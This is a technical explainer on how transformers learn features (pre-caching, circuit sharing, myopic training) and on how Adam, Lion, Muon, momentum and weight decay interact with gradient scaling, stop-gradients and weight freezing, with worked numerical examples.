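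The shared part matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps predict the next token at some positions, the weights that compute it will also compute it at positions where it has no immediate use. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. It is another way a seemingly useless feature can arise, and myopic training does not remove it.

One experiment removes circuit sharing by training a model with untied weights, with one set for positions up to a chosen point and another for the rest. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, and gradients still flow back through attention unless the training is also myopic. The table shows the first gradients for the two-position network when w is replaced by w_1 at the first position and w_2 at the second.

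| Training | Gradient of the weight at position 1 | Gradient of the weight at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −5 | −5 |
| Myopic | −3 | −3 |
| Untied | −1 | −4 |
| Untied and myopic | 1 | −4 |

Gradient descent raises the weight at the first position in the first three rows, although this makes the first prediction worse. Only the combination of both interventions lowers it. (In this tiny network, further training brings w_1 down to zero in both untied runs, because w_2 alone can then correct the second prediction. A signal from later positions leaves a lasting feature only if those positions can't do the work themselves.)

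Rofin and colleagues tried all four combinations on two small tasks, using two-layer transformers and ten seeds. In the Majority task, the model receives ten random tokens and must output the most frequent one. In Conditioned Majority, it must output the token that most often came right after the token A. The second task needs a circuit much like the induction circuit, in which a first-layer head attends to the preceding token and a second-layer head finds the positions that follow an A. Within the random tokens, neither the majority so far nor the preceding token helps predict the next token.

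The accuracies are for the first token of the answer:

| Task | Ordinary | Untied | Myopic | Untied and myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Conditioned Majority failed in both myopic versions but in neither of the other two. Rofin and colleagues explain that nothing trains the first-layer head to store the preceding token unless it gets a signal from later positions. The myopic models probably learned a cruder rule, favouring whichever token is common overall. This can often give an acceptable answer because there are only three different tokens and ties are frequent.

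This is the most direct evidence in either paper about how a circuit forms. At least in this task, the previous-token head needs the gradient that flows back to it through the later head. But in ordinary text, the preceding token often helps predict the next one, so a previous-token head could form because it is immediately useful, and an induction head could then use it. Neither paper checks its myopic language models for induction heads.

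The researchers also probed for the two features at the positions where they were useless. The untied myopic models represented them worst, and allowing either pre-caching or circuit sharing improved the probes. On Conditioned Majority, however, the untied model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one and represented the preceding token better. The pre-cached gradient clearly drove this feature in the untied model, but the ordinary model showed no clear pattern. The researchers suggest that the shared gradient had led the ordinary model to a less robust shortcut. Untying the weights may therefore change which circuit forms as well as remove a source of signal.

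### Stopping gradients before or after the keys and values

Both papers call their method myopic training, but their descriptions put the stop-gradient in different places. The program in Wu and colleagues' appendix detaches a copy of the earlier hidden states, then multiplies it by the key and value matrices. Rofin and colleagues write that it is enough to stop gradients after computing the keys and values, except those of the current token. Their appendices describe the other methods in detail but add nothing on this point.

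No gradient reaches the earlier hidden states in either case. The difference lies in how the key and value matrices themselves learn. Suppose that position i gives position j the attention weight a_ij, that h_j is the hidden state there, and that u_i is the gradient of L_i at the head's weighted average of values. The gradient of the value matrix W_V from this loss is

Σ_j a_ij · u_i · h_jᵀ

A stop-gradient placed before W_V keeps all the terms in the matrix's gradient, so every position the head attends to updates W_V. If it is placed after W_V, only the term for the current position remains, a_ii · u_i · h_iᵀ.

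Suppose each vector is a single number, and a head at position 2 puts 0.9 of its attention on position 1 and 0.1 on position 2. Let h_1 = 2, h_2 = −1, u_2 = 1 and the value weight be 1.

| Stop-gradient | Gradient of the value weight | Signal to h_1 through the values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Before the value weight | 1.7 | 0 |
| After the value weight | −0.1 | 0 |

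The later placement nearly removes the gradient here and reverses its sign. The same happens to the key matrix, because the gradient of a position's attention score for itself is also proportional to a_ii. A previous-token head puts hardly any attention on its own position, so its key and value matrices would barely learn, while its query and output matrices would still learn from all positions.

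Wu and colleagues deliberately stop the gradient before the keys and values, which they treat as part of the computation at the position that reads them. They note that this choice affects how myopic training is defined. If the keys and values are instead treated as part of the earlier position's computation, it is consistent to stop the gradient after them. But this also restricts how well the current position can learn to read what earlier positions already contain, which is what the breadcrumbs hypothesis is about. A larger myopia gap under this placement would therefore not necessarily mean more pre-caching.

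It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In their freezing experiments, Dong and colleagues found that a transformer can do retrieval tasks with untrained queries and keys, so poorly trained keys need not prevent a model from doing a task. In the task with sines, the myopic models failed even though the stop-gradient came before the matrices, which shows that losing the signal to earlier positions can be enough to cause failure. The success on Majority provides little evidence either way, since that task needs only a head that attends equally to all positions, which does not require trained keys.

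Training Conditioned Majority with both placements would answer the question for that task. A check that takes less compute is to freeze the key and value matrices at random values in an otherwise ordinary run. If the model still solves the task, poorly trained keys and values cannot explain the 76%.

### Dividing an Adam step

Rofin and colleagues also used the three-way split to trace features in ordinary training, without removing anything. They trained a model and fitted linear probes to it, each giving the direction of one feature in the residual stream. They then repeated the run with the same seed and data order, calculating at each step how far each part of the update moved the feature's value towards its value in the finished model. The sum over all steps is that part's integrated influence, which is positive if the part helped to build the feature. This measure does not depend on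 placing the stop-gradient at the keys and values, because here the stop-gradient acts on the residual stream itself.

In plain gradient descent, the update is proportional to the gradient, so it splits as the gradient does. The experiments used Adam, which divides by a running measure of the gradient's size, and that measure doesn't split into a sum. The researchers therefore keep a separate running average m of the gradient for each part but use one common denominator, computed from the full gradient:

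step = −η · (m_direct + m_pre-cached + m_shared) / (√v + ε)

Here v is Adam's running average of the squared gradient, ε is a tiny constant, and both m and v include Adam's usual correction for the first steps. The three parts add up exactly to Adam's step.

A part's contribution to an Adam step does not show what Adam would have done without that part. In the two-position network, the direct part of the gradient is 1, the pre-cached part is −2 and the remaining part is −4, so the full gradient is −5. On its first step, Adam divides each part by 5, so they contribute −0.2η, 0.4η and 0.8η to a total step of η. The pre-cached part accounts for 40% of the step, but if myopic training removes it, the full gradient is −3, Adam divides by 3, and the first step is still η. The direct part contributes −0.2η here but would produce a step of −η on its own.

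Parts of the gradient with opposite signs can also look large compared with the total step. If the direct gradient is 3 and the pre-cached gradient is −2, the total is 1, and a step of −η is divided into parts of −3η and 2η. The influences therefore exactly divide up the steps that Adam took in one run, but showing that a feature needs pre-caching still requires a run without pre-caching. The sum of the influences only approximates the change in the feature, because it treats the effect of each step as linear.

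### Othello and children's stories

The main application is to OthelloGPT models, small transformers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Their only input is a list of moves, but probes can recover much of the board from their activations. Earlier studies disagreed about how reliable this internal board is. Rofin and colleagues classed an occupied square as useful for the next prediction if switching the colour of its piece would change the set of legal next moves.

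Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones, and the difference grew with depth. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the integrated influence of each part of the gradient.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
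| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as the theory predicts. The other two influences are positive, and the shared influence is probably the larger of them. That makes sense in Othello, because a square that doesn't matter on one move often matters a few moves later, and the model uses the same weights for both moves.

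The evidence comes from a single training run, so the intervals don't capture variation between seeds. The researchers calculated the influence only for the 16 central squares and only at every fourth move, and they describe the results for individual positions as noisy. A myopic OthelloGPT represented the board much less well, but its training was unstable and it also predicted moves less well, so its weaker board representation may partly be due to worse training overall.

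The language experiments used four-layer models trained with ten seeds on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 in ordinary training and 3.29 in myopic training. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations still worked about equally well in both. The direct influence on these features was also larger than the pre-cached influence in every layer, so features for simple syntax can evidently form without pre-caching.

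The exception was a feature for how far into the original story a token occurs. The models saw only 64-token extracts, so they had to infer this from the content. In the two middle layers, the pre-cached influence on this feature was larger than the direct influence, and it began only partway through training. The researchers take this as a hint that a circuit was forming at that point, though they did not identify one.

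The myopia gap in the TinyStories models is 0.76, about six times the gap of 0.12 in GPT-2. This is surprising if pre-caching increases with size, because the TinyStories models are far smaller. The difference might come from the data or the length of training (1,000 updates against roughly 9,000). If the program stopped gradients after the keys and values, as the text describes, the myopic models were also worse at learning to read earlier positions, which could widen the gap. The loss alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, but they report a higher loss and don't compare generated stories.

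### Pre-caching and predicting ahead

Retraining a large model to trace its features would be very expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues ablated about 14,600 features one at a time in the finished model. For each feature, they divided the ablation's effect on later predictions by its effect on the next one. They show that this ratio approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only near the end of training and for a model that fits its data perfectly. Features related to code or the formal structure of text were more common at both extremes of the ratio.

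Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one, and checked which features it relied on. If the model predicted ahead mainly by pre-caching, the map should rely most on features with a high ratio. Instead, its reliance on a feature was negatively correlated with the feature's ratio at every distance. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It counts against the idea that pre-cached features are the main source of information about upcoming tokens. But it comes from ablating a finished model, and a feature that first formed because of later losses may since have become useful for the next token too.

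The answer may also depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation contains about the tokens it will later generate. On text from a formal grammar, this information was mostly about the next few tokens, but on path-finding problems a good deal of it was about distant ones. Pre-caching is a plausible cause because in path-finding, as in the task with sines, early computation can help many steps later. The measurement cannot distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, but training the same models myopically on the same problems could.

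## Scaling a component's gradient under Adam

Myopic training and the other stop-gradient experiments removed part of the learning signal completely. An experimenter may instead want a component to keep learning, but more slowly, to see whether a circuit forms later or in a different way. Multiplying the component's parameter gradient by a small constant k before the optimizer uses it slows learning in plain gradient descent, but has almost no effect with Adam if k stays the same throughout training.

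### Why a constant factor cancels

For a weight w with gradient g, Adam's two running averages are

m_t = β₁ · m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · g_t

v_t = β₂ · v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g_t²

Both start at zero, and β₁ and β₂ (often 0.9 and 0.999) determine how slowly they forget. Because they start at zero, the averages are too small at first, so Adam corrects them:

m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁^t) and v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂^t)

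The step is then

w_t = w_(t−1) − η · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

Suppose that an experimenter multiplies the gradient of w by a positive constant k at every step. After the first step, m is k times its usual value and v is k² times its usual value. If this holds after any step, it also holds after the next, because both terms in the formula for m contain one factor of k and both terms in the formula for v contain two. With ε = 0, the step is therefore

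η · k·m̂_t / √(k²·v̂_t) = η · m̂_t / √v̂_t

which is the step without scaling. Since w makes its usual move, the next forward and backward passes are also the same as usual, and so is the rest of the run, for every weight in the network. (This leaves out weight decay.)

Blake, Orr and Luschi (2023) prove a version of this result in *Unit Scaling*. They train networks in number formats with very few bits, where small gradients can vanish, so they multiply values in the forward and backward passes by constants to keep them in range. To show that these constants don't spoil training, they prove that any operation whose output is multiplied by one constant and whose gradients are multiplied by others trains in the same way as some operation with ordinary, correct gradients. Under Adam with ε = 0, the two operations have identical weights at every step, whereas under plain gradient descent the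 weights match only after rescaling, because scaling the gradient changes the speed of learning.

### Gradient scaling and component learning rates

A component learning rate acts after Adam has normalized the gradient, so the normalization does not cancel it. To show the difference, the table gives the value of c in the three-weight network after one step from 0.5, with a general learning rate of 0.01.

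| Intervention on c | Gradient the optimizer receives | c after a plain gradient step | c after an Adam step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Gradient multiplied by 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.484 | 0.49 |
| Component learning rate of 0.001 | 16 | 0.484 | 0.499 |

In plain gradient descent, scaling component c's gradient by 0.1 and scaling its learning rate by 0.1 both cut the step to a tenth. On Adam's first step, m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its absolute value, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate. Scaling c's gradient therefore leaves the step almost unchanged, while scaling its learning rate still cuts the step to a tenth.

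The two Adam runs end in different solutions. With the scaled gradient, training proceeds as it would without intervention, so c changes sign and a stays positive. With the component learning rate, c falls so slowly that a crosses zero first. c's gradient then changes sign, so c stays positive and a ends up negative, as when c was frozen. An experimenter who used gradient scaling might conclude that slowing the component does not affect the outcome, even though the component had trained at full speed.

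Liu and Gu (2026), in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, use the same property to work out how learning rates should change as a network gets wider. They note that under AdamW, the learning rate sets the size of each weight's update, whatever the scale of the raw gradient. Under plain gradient descent, the update also depends on the gradient's scale, so they have to derive different learning-rate rules for weights whose gradients differ in size.

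Adam also makes gradient scaling a poor approximation to freezing. As k decreases, the component's step stays at full size until the scaled gradient is about as small as ε. For c on the first step, with a gradient of 16 and ε = 10⁻⁸, k would have to be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to halve the step. Runs with k = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 would therefore be practically identical, while in a run with k = 0 the step would be zero and c would never learn.

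### Gradients close to ε

With a steady gradient g, both running averages settle, and the size of Adam's step as a fraction of the learning rate is

k·|g| / (k·|g| + ε)

For ε = 10⁻⁸ this gives:

| Gradient g | k = 1 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Scaling by 0.1 barely changes the step when the gradient is 10⁻⁴, but nearly halves it when the gradient is 10⁻⁷. The effect of k therefore depends on the size of the component's gradient. If that gradient shrinks as the loss falls, the component might train normally at first and slow down later, even though k stays constant.

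The formula also depends on whether ε is inside or outside the square root. In *LDAdam*, Robert, Safaryan and colleagues (2024) write Adam's step with ε inside the root, as √(v̂ + ε), but put it outside when they describe a related method. With ε = 10⁻⁸ inside the root and a gradient of 10⁻⁴, the step is 0.71 of the learning rate for k = 1 and 0.10 for k = 0.1, so scaling the gradient to a tenth cuts the step to about a seventh. A study that scales gradients should therefore report the value of ε and where its optimizer adds it.

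### Changing the factor during training

The proof assumes that k is constant from the first step. An experimenter who wants to slow a component down only for a certain period, such as the steps just before a circuit usually appears, has to change k partway through training. Adam's averages then contain gradients from before and after the change. Because β₂ is closer to one than β₁ is, the average of squared gradients adjusts far more slowly than the average of gradients.

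Suppose that the gradient is steady at g, both averages have settled, and k changes from 1 to 0.1. After n more steps, with ε = 0,

m = g · [0.1 + 0.9 · β₁ⁿ]

v = g² · [0.01 + 0.99 · β₂ⁿ]

The table gives the resulting step as a multiple of the normal one, for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The last column shows the reverse change, from a settled k of 0.1 back to 1.

| Steps since the change | k goes from 1 to 0.1 | k goes from 0.1 to 1 |
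|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

After a reduction in its gradient, the component slows to about a tenth of its normal speed within 50 steps, as the experimenter intended, but then gradually speeds up again and is mostly back to normal by 5,000 steps.

When the full gradient is restored, Adam's denominator still reflects the earlier, smaller gradients, so the component's updates are up to 5.2 times their normal size and remain larger than normal for more than a thousand steps. If a circuit forms soon after the restoration, it may have needed this component to learn, but the oversized updates could equally have caused it to form. Using a component learning rate avoids this problem, because a change to it takes effect at once and does not alter Adam's averages of past gradients.

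The length of this transition depends on β₂. With β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models, updates recover to 0.79 of their normal size 100 steps after the gradient is reduced, and restoring the full gradient makes them at most about 1.1 times their normal size. The same experiment can therefore give different results under different Adam settings, which papers might not report.

These figures are for a steady gradient. Real gradients vary from batch to batch, and the component's gradient usually changes as the rest of the network learns, so an actual run will match the table only roughly. Logging how far the component's weights move at each step shows how strong the intervention was.

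A factor that keeps changing never cancels completely. In the masking experiments of Cloud, Shilov and their colleagues, for instance, the factor is zero on some data and one on the rest. If a mask removes a component's gradient in 99 of every 100 batches, chosen at random, and the gradient is otherwise steady, the average gradient falls to a hundredth. The average squared gradient also falls to a hundredth, so its square root falls only to a tenth. Adam divides one by the other, and the component moves at about a tenth of its normal speed, ten times as fast as the share of unmasked batches would suggest. (Gradient clipping, which shrinks all gradients when their combined size is too large, also applies a factor that changes from step to step.)

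### Scaling at an activation

Everything so far concerned a factor applied to the component's own weights. The experimenter can also apply k to the activation gradient at the component's output, by replacing u in the forward pass with

k·u + (1 − k)·sg(u)

Cloud and colleagues implement their masks in the same way. The prediction doesn't change, and k = 0 gives an ordinary stop-gradient.

In the three-weight network, setting k = 0.1 reduces ∂L/∂u from 16 to 1.6. The gradient of c also falls to 1.6. For the upstream weight a, the contribution through c falls from 8 to 0.8 while the contribution through the bypass remains −4, so the total gradient of a changes from 4 to −3.2.

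| k at u | Gradient of c | Gradient of a | First Adam step of c | First Adam step of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.6 | 9.6 | 0.8 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | −0.8 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | −3.2 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | +0.01 |

Adam normalizes the sum of the two contributions, so it can't undo a factor applied to only one of them. Adam's first step doesn't change as k falls from 1 to 0.6. At k = 0.5 the two contributions to a's gradient are equal and opposite, and below that the first step of a reverses. The experimenter meant to slow the component down, but it moves as fast as before in every row except the last.

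The same happens in a transformer. If F adds its output to the residual stream, scaling the gradient at that output by k changes the gradient at h from g + Jᵀ · g to g + k · Jᵀ · g. The weights of F receive a gradient k times as large, and Adam cancels that factor. Upstream weights receive a different mix of the gradient through F and the gradient around it, and Adam does not undo that change. Activation-level scaling can therefore weaken the gradient that passes upstream through a component, but it is a bad way to slow the component's own learning.

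Blake and colleagues give a short proof that such a factor does more than rescale the gradient. Their example is a skip connection around a squaring operation, x + x², whose derivative is 1 + 2x. If only the gradient through the square is multiplied by k, the backward pass uses 1 + 2kx instead. For k = 0.1, this gives 1.2 rather than 3 at x = 1, and 0.8 rather than −1 at x = −1. No single constant can turn one derivative into the other, because their signs match at x = 1 but differ at x = −1.

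They also prove that a model's gradients are correct, up to a constant for each weight, if the forward and backward scaling factors differ only on cut-edges, which are connections whose removal would split the network's computational graph in two. Gradient scaling leaves the forward pass alone, so its two factors always differ, and the theorem's guarantee covers it only on a cut-edge. The connection from a weight to the one operation that uses it is always a cut-edge, but the connection from u to the prediction is not, because removing it leaves the two sides joined by the bypass.

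In a network without a bypass, every upstream gradient passes through the component and is scaled by the same factor k. Adam cancels this factor for all of them, so scaling the activation gradient to a tenth has no effect.

If a language model uses its embedding table only at the input, scaling the gradient at the embedding layer's output by 0.1 shrinks the table's whole gradient to a tenth, and Adam cancels the factor. But in many models, including Bogoychev's translation models, the output layer uses the same table. The table's gradient is then the sum of a contribution from the input side, which shrinks, and one from the output side, which doesn't. The scaling therefore shifts the table's learning towards its role in the output layer, and Adam doesn't correct this.

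### Shared and separate optimizers

Researchers have tested this distinction directly in networks trained on several tasks, which usually consist of a shared backbone followed by a separate head for each task. The total loss is a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. Each task's weight acts like k, because it multiplies the whole gradient of that task's head but only one of several contributions to the backbone's gradient. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) prove that Adam cancels a constant task weight in the heads if the backbone is fixed, but does not cancel it in the backbone.

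They checked the proof with a small network that estimated depth in two different units. In one setting, they multiplied the first task's loss by 10 and the second's by a small fraction (the paper gives both 0.1 and 0.01). With the backbone frozen, these loss weights changed the size of the heads' updates under plain gradient descent but had no effect under Adam. When the backbone was also trained, the heads' first Adam updates still matched, but the runs then diverged because the backbones had started learning different things. With a separate Adam optimizer for each task, the updates matched throughout the network.

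Separate optimizers keep separate averages, so each task's gradient is normalized before the steps are added together. The weight a in the three-weight network shows what this does. Suppose that one Adam optimizer handles the contribution through c and another handles the contribution through the bypass. On the first step, the contributions of 8 and −4 become steps of −0.01 and +0.01, which cancel. Scaling the gradient at u by 0.1 changes 8 to 0.8, but the step it produces is still −0.01, so the factor no longer matters. However, a now stays at 1 on the first step, even without any scaling, whereas a single Adam optimizer would lower it. Separate optimizers remove the effect of scale by giving both contributions the same weight, which is itself a change to training. (Rofin and colleagues avoided this when they traced the sources of features, by dividing all parts of the gradient by one common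 denominator.)

Elich and colleagues also compared optimizers on two standard image datasets. On Cityscapes, which contains street scenes, the network labels objects and estimates depth. On NYUv2, which contains indoor scenes, it also predicts the orientation of surfaces. The scores give the average percentage by which the network does worse than networks trained on one task each, so lower is better and a negative score is an improvement. All runs in the table weighted the tasks equally. SegNet and DeepLabV3+ are network architectures.

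| Optimizer | Cityscapes, SegNet | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | NYUv2, SegNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 86.2 | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| One shared Adam | 79.4 | −0.8 | 10.1 |
| One Adam per task | 21.3 | −1.8 | 1.0 |

The largest improvement, from 79.4 to 21.3, came almost entirely from depth estimation. The relative depth error was about 30 in a network trained on depth alone, 110 with a shared Adam optimizer and 52 with separate optimizers. Object-labelling scores barely changed. The labelling task had evidently dominated the backbone under the shared optimizer. For DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, the difference between shared and separate Adam is about as large as the variation between the three seeds, so it may be due to chance.

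Invariance to scale doesn't fully explain these results. In its ideal form, uncertainty weighting divides each task's loss by its current value and treats that value as a constant, which amounts to minimizing L / sg(L). Changing a task's units then has no effect on the network's weights, whichever optimizer is used. The runs on Cityscapes with SegNet learned the weighting during training instead of calculating the ideal value. Uncertainty weighting scored 5.4 there with Adam but 88.4 with gradient descent, which was no better than equal weights. Adam must therefore have contributed something else, perhaps by giving each weight its own step size.

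### Scaling the gradient from part of the data

Training examples can mix in the same way as tasks. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) studies models that each forecast many kinds of series, from electricity use to tourist numbers. Such models usually rescale each series to a standard range before processing it. Many then convert the forecast back to its original units before computing the loss. With a squared error, this multiplies each example's gradient by the square of its series' scale, so series with large values dominate training.

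To isolate the effect, the researchers trained a small transformer on three sine waves with scales of roughly 1, 3.2 and 10, which gave their gradients weights of about 1, 10 and 100. Under plain gradient descent, the model learned the largest wave about 50 times as fast as the smallest. Under Adam, it learned the largest only about 10 times as fast, and the waves reached the same accuracy after about 10, 20 and 105 steps, from largest to smallest. When the researchers computed the loss on the rescaled values instead, all three took about 10 steps under Adam.

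Two controls support this explanation. Giving all the waves the same amplitude removed the gap, so the smallest wave was not inherently harder to learn. Rescaling the full gradient to a fixed length at every step did not remove the gap. The optimizer receives one gradient for the whole batch, in which the largest wave already has 100 times the weight of the smallest, and rescaling the total leaves that ratio unchanged.

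The effect persists in larger models. Stepka and colleagues trained four forecasting architectures with AdamW, using both versions of the loss for each and keeping the data, starting weights and learning rate the same. Computing the loss on rescaled values lowered the forecasting error in all 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but lowered a second error measure in only 21. AdamW would have cancelled a factor shared by every series, so the improvement must come from the balance between series.

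Even under Adam, an experimenter can use gradient scaling to change how much a component learns from different kinds of data. Multiplying a head's gradient by 0.1 on all text has almost no effect. Multiplying it by 0.1 only on text with repeated sequences, in batches that also contain other text, makes the head learn relatively less from repetition. This changes the direction of the head's steps but leaves their size roughly the same.

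### Optimizers other than Adam

Some optimizers use only the sign of each weight's gradient. The simplest, signSGD, moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, so multiplying a weight's whole gradient by a positive constant has no effect. Elich and colleagues tested a version with momentum, a running average of past gradients. On Cityscapes with DeepLabV3+, it scored 3.1, far better than the 46.9 of ordinary gradient descent with momentum (lower is better). In the two SegNet comparisons, using it instead of ordinary gradient descent with momentum made practically no difference.

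Lion, a newer optimizer, also takes the sign of a running average of gradients. It has no average of squared gradients and needs no ε, so a constant factor cancels exactly, however small it is. If k changes mid-run while the gradient keeps its sign, Lion's steps don't change. If the sign varies between batches, gradients from before a reduction in k count for more than new ones until they decay out of the average, so the component is slower to change direction.

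Muon replaces the running average of each weight matrix's gradient with an approximately orthogonal matrix. If the matrix is square, this means its rows all have length close to 1 and are nearly perpendicular to each other. Multiplying the entire matrix's gradient by a constant factor therefore doesn't change the update. But the query weights of all heads in a layer are often stored in one matrix, so an experimenter who wants to slow one head would scale only some of its rows.

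A matrix with two rows, one for each of two very small heads, shows the result. Suppose that the averaged gradient is (1, 0) for the first head and (1, 1) for the second:

| | Muon's direction for head 1 | Muon's direction for head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | (0.89, −0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| Head 2 scaled by 0.1 | (1.00, −0.09) | (0.09, 1.00) |

The second head's step is as long as before, so scaling its gradient has not slowed it down. Both heads now move in different directions than before, including the one whose gradient the experimenter left alone. With Muon, the experimenter also has to apply a component learning rate for one head to that head's rows after the optimizer orthogonalizes the matrix.

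## Zero learning rate, zero gradient and weight decay

A weight can still change when its gradient is zero, because most optimizers also apply momentum from earlier steps and weight decay. A stop-gradient at a component's output, or a mask on its parameter gradients, therefore keeps the component's weights fixed only under some optimizer settings.

There are four states in which a component appears not to learn:

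- At a learning rate of zero, the optimizer processes the gradient as usual and multiplies the finished step by zero.
- With a zero gradient, the optimizer makes a full update, using 0 as the gradient.
- With an absent gradient, the weight's `.grad` field in PyTorch holds `None` instead of a number, and the optimizer skips the weight.
- A weight left out of the optimizer gets no updates, whatever its gradient.

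### When PyTorch skips a weight

PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad* clears old gradients between training steps. Current versions replace them with `None` by default, while older versions filled them with zeros. According to its documentation, optimizers take a step if the gradient is 0 but skip it if the gradient is `None`.

Several users discovered this difference when weights they had frozen kept changing. In *Detached weights still being updated*, gathierry wanted to freeze a convolutional layer after five steps and detached its output from then on, but the layer's average weight kept changing. The optimizer was SGD (gradient descent on random batches of data) with momentum and a little weight decay. Clearing the gradients to `None` solved the problem. The weights still moved without weight decay but stopped moving without momentum, so momentum was the main cause. Any effect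 of weight decay could easily have gone unnoticed in this test, because at these settings it shrinks a weight by only one part in 100,000 per step.

In *Parameters with requires_grad = False are updated during training*, Doyup switched off `requires_grad` for a layer partway through a run. The layer's gradient was zero after the backward pass but not after the optimizer's step. This fits an earlier suggestion by another user, K. Frank, that the optimizer adds weight decay to the gradient before using it.

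In *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, the user ptrblck demonstrates the same thing with one weight, Adam and a learning rate of 1. After an ordinary step, ptrblck switches off `requires_grad` and sets the gradient to 1,000 by hand. The weight moves from −1.87 to −2.61, because the optimizer checks `.grad` and ignores `requires_grad`. ptrblck then sets the gradient to zero, and the weight still moves, to −3.19. When the gradient is set to `None`, the weight stays at that value.

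Interventions that seem equivalent can therefore leave a weight in different states:

| Intervention in PyTorch | Gradient that the optimizer finds |
|---|---|
| `requires_grad_(False)` from the start | Absent |
| `requires_grad_(False)` or `detach` partway through, old gradients cleared to `None` | Absent |
| The same, old gradients filled with zeros | Zero |
| Activation gradient multiplied by 0 | Zero |
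| Parameter gradient multiplied by 0 | Zero |

Freezing a single attention head is particularly awkward when one matrix holds the query weights of all heads, because the `.grad` field, the `requires_grad` setting and the learning rate all apply to the whole matrix. Even if an experimenter sets one head's part of the gradient to zero, momentum and weight decay can still change that head's weights. To avoid this, the experimenter can store the head's weights separately and freeze them, or copy the saved values back after every step.

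### Where weight decay enters the step

The simplest form of weight decay is an L2 penalty, which adds λw to the gradient of each weight w, where λ sets the strength. PyTorch uses this form for the `weight_decay` option of both Adam and SGD. AdamW is Adam with decoupled weight decay, which instead subtracts a fraction of each weight in a separate operation.

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows that an L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay are equivalent in plain SGD but not in Adam, and proposes AdamW, which uses the decoupled form. In SGD with learning rate η, an L2 penalty of strength λ shrinks a weight w by ηλw per step, the same amount as a decoupled decay of ηλ. Adam multiplies each weight's gradient by a factor M that depends on that weight's gradient history, so the penalty shrinks the weight by ηMλw. Because M differs between weights, no single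 λ can reproduce a uniform decay. The paper reports that decoupling gave a 15% relative improvement in test error on image classification.

Writing Adam(g) for m̂ / (√v̂ + ε), the update rules are:

| Optimizer | New value of w, for a loss gradient g |
|---|---|
| SGD with L2 penalty | w − η · (g + λw) |
| Adam with L2 penalty | w − η · Adam(g + λw) |
| AdamW in PyTorch and Optax | w − η · Adam(g) − η · λ · w |
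| AdamW in the original paper | w − η_t · (α · Adam(g) + λ · w) |

The last row splits the learning rate into a constant base step size α and a multiplier η_t that follows a schedule, for example falling from 1 to 0 over the run. The decay depends on η_t but not on α, whereas PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* multiplies the decay by the whole learning rate. The documentation of Optax, an optimizer library for the JAX framework, gives the same formula as PyTorch and notes that it differs from the paper.

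### One weight under four optimizers

The table shows the value of a weight that starts at 1, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1. It assumes that the optimizer has no earlier gradients in memory and that SGD uses no momentum. In the paper's form, α is 0.001 and η_t is 1.

| Optimizer | Learning rate zero | Gradient zero, after one step | Gradient zero, later | Gradient absent or weight left out |
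|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 penalty | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.37 after 10,000 steps | 1 |
| Adam with L2 penalty | 1 | 0.999 | about 0.26 after 1,000 steps | 1 |
| AdamW in PyTorch and Optax | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.37 after 10,000 steps | 1 |
| AdamW in the paper | 0.9 after one step if α = 0; 1 if η_t = 0 | 0.9 | 0.35 after 10 steps | 1 |

The last column describes PyTorch-style programs, which skip any weight that has no gradient, so that weight doesn't decay. JAX programs normally pass Optax a gradient for every weight, so blocking a gradient usually makes it zero. Optax's `mask` option can exempt the component from decay, but according to its documentation, the Adam part of the update still applies to every parameter.

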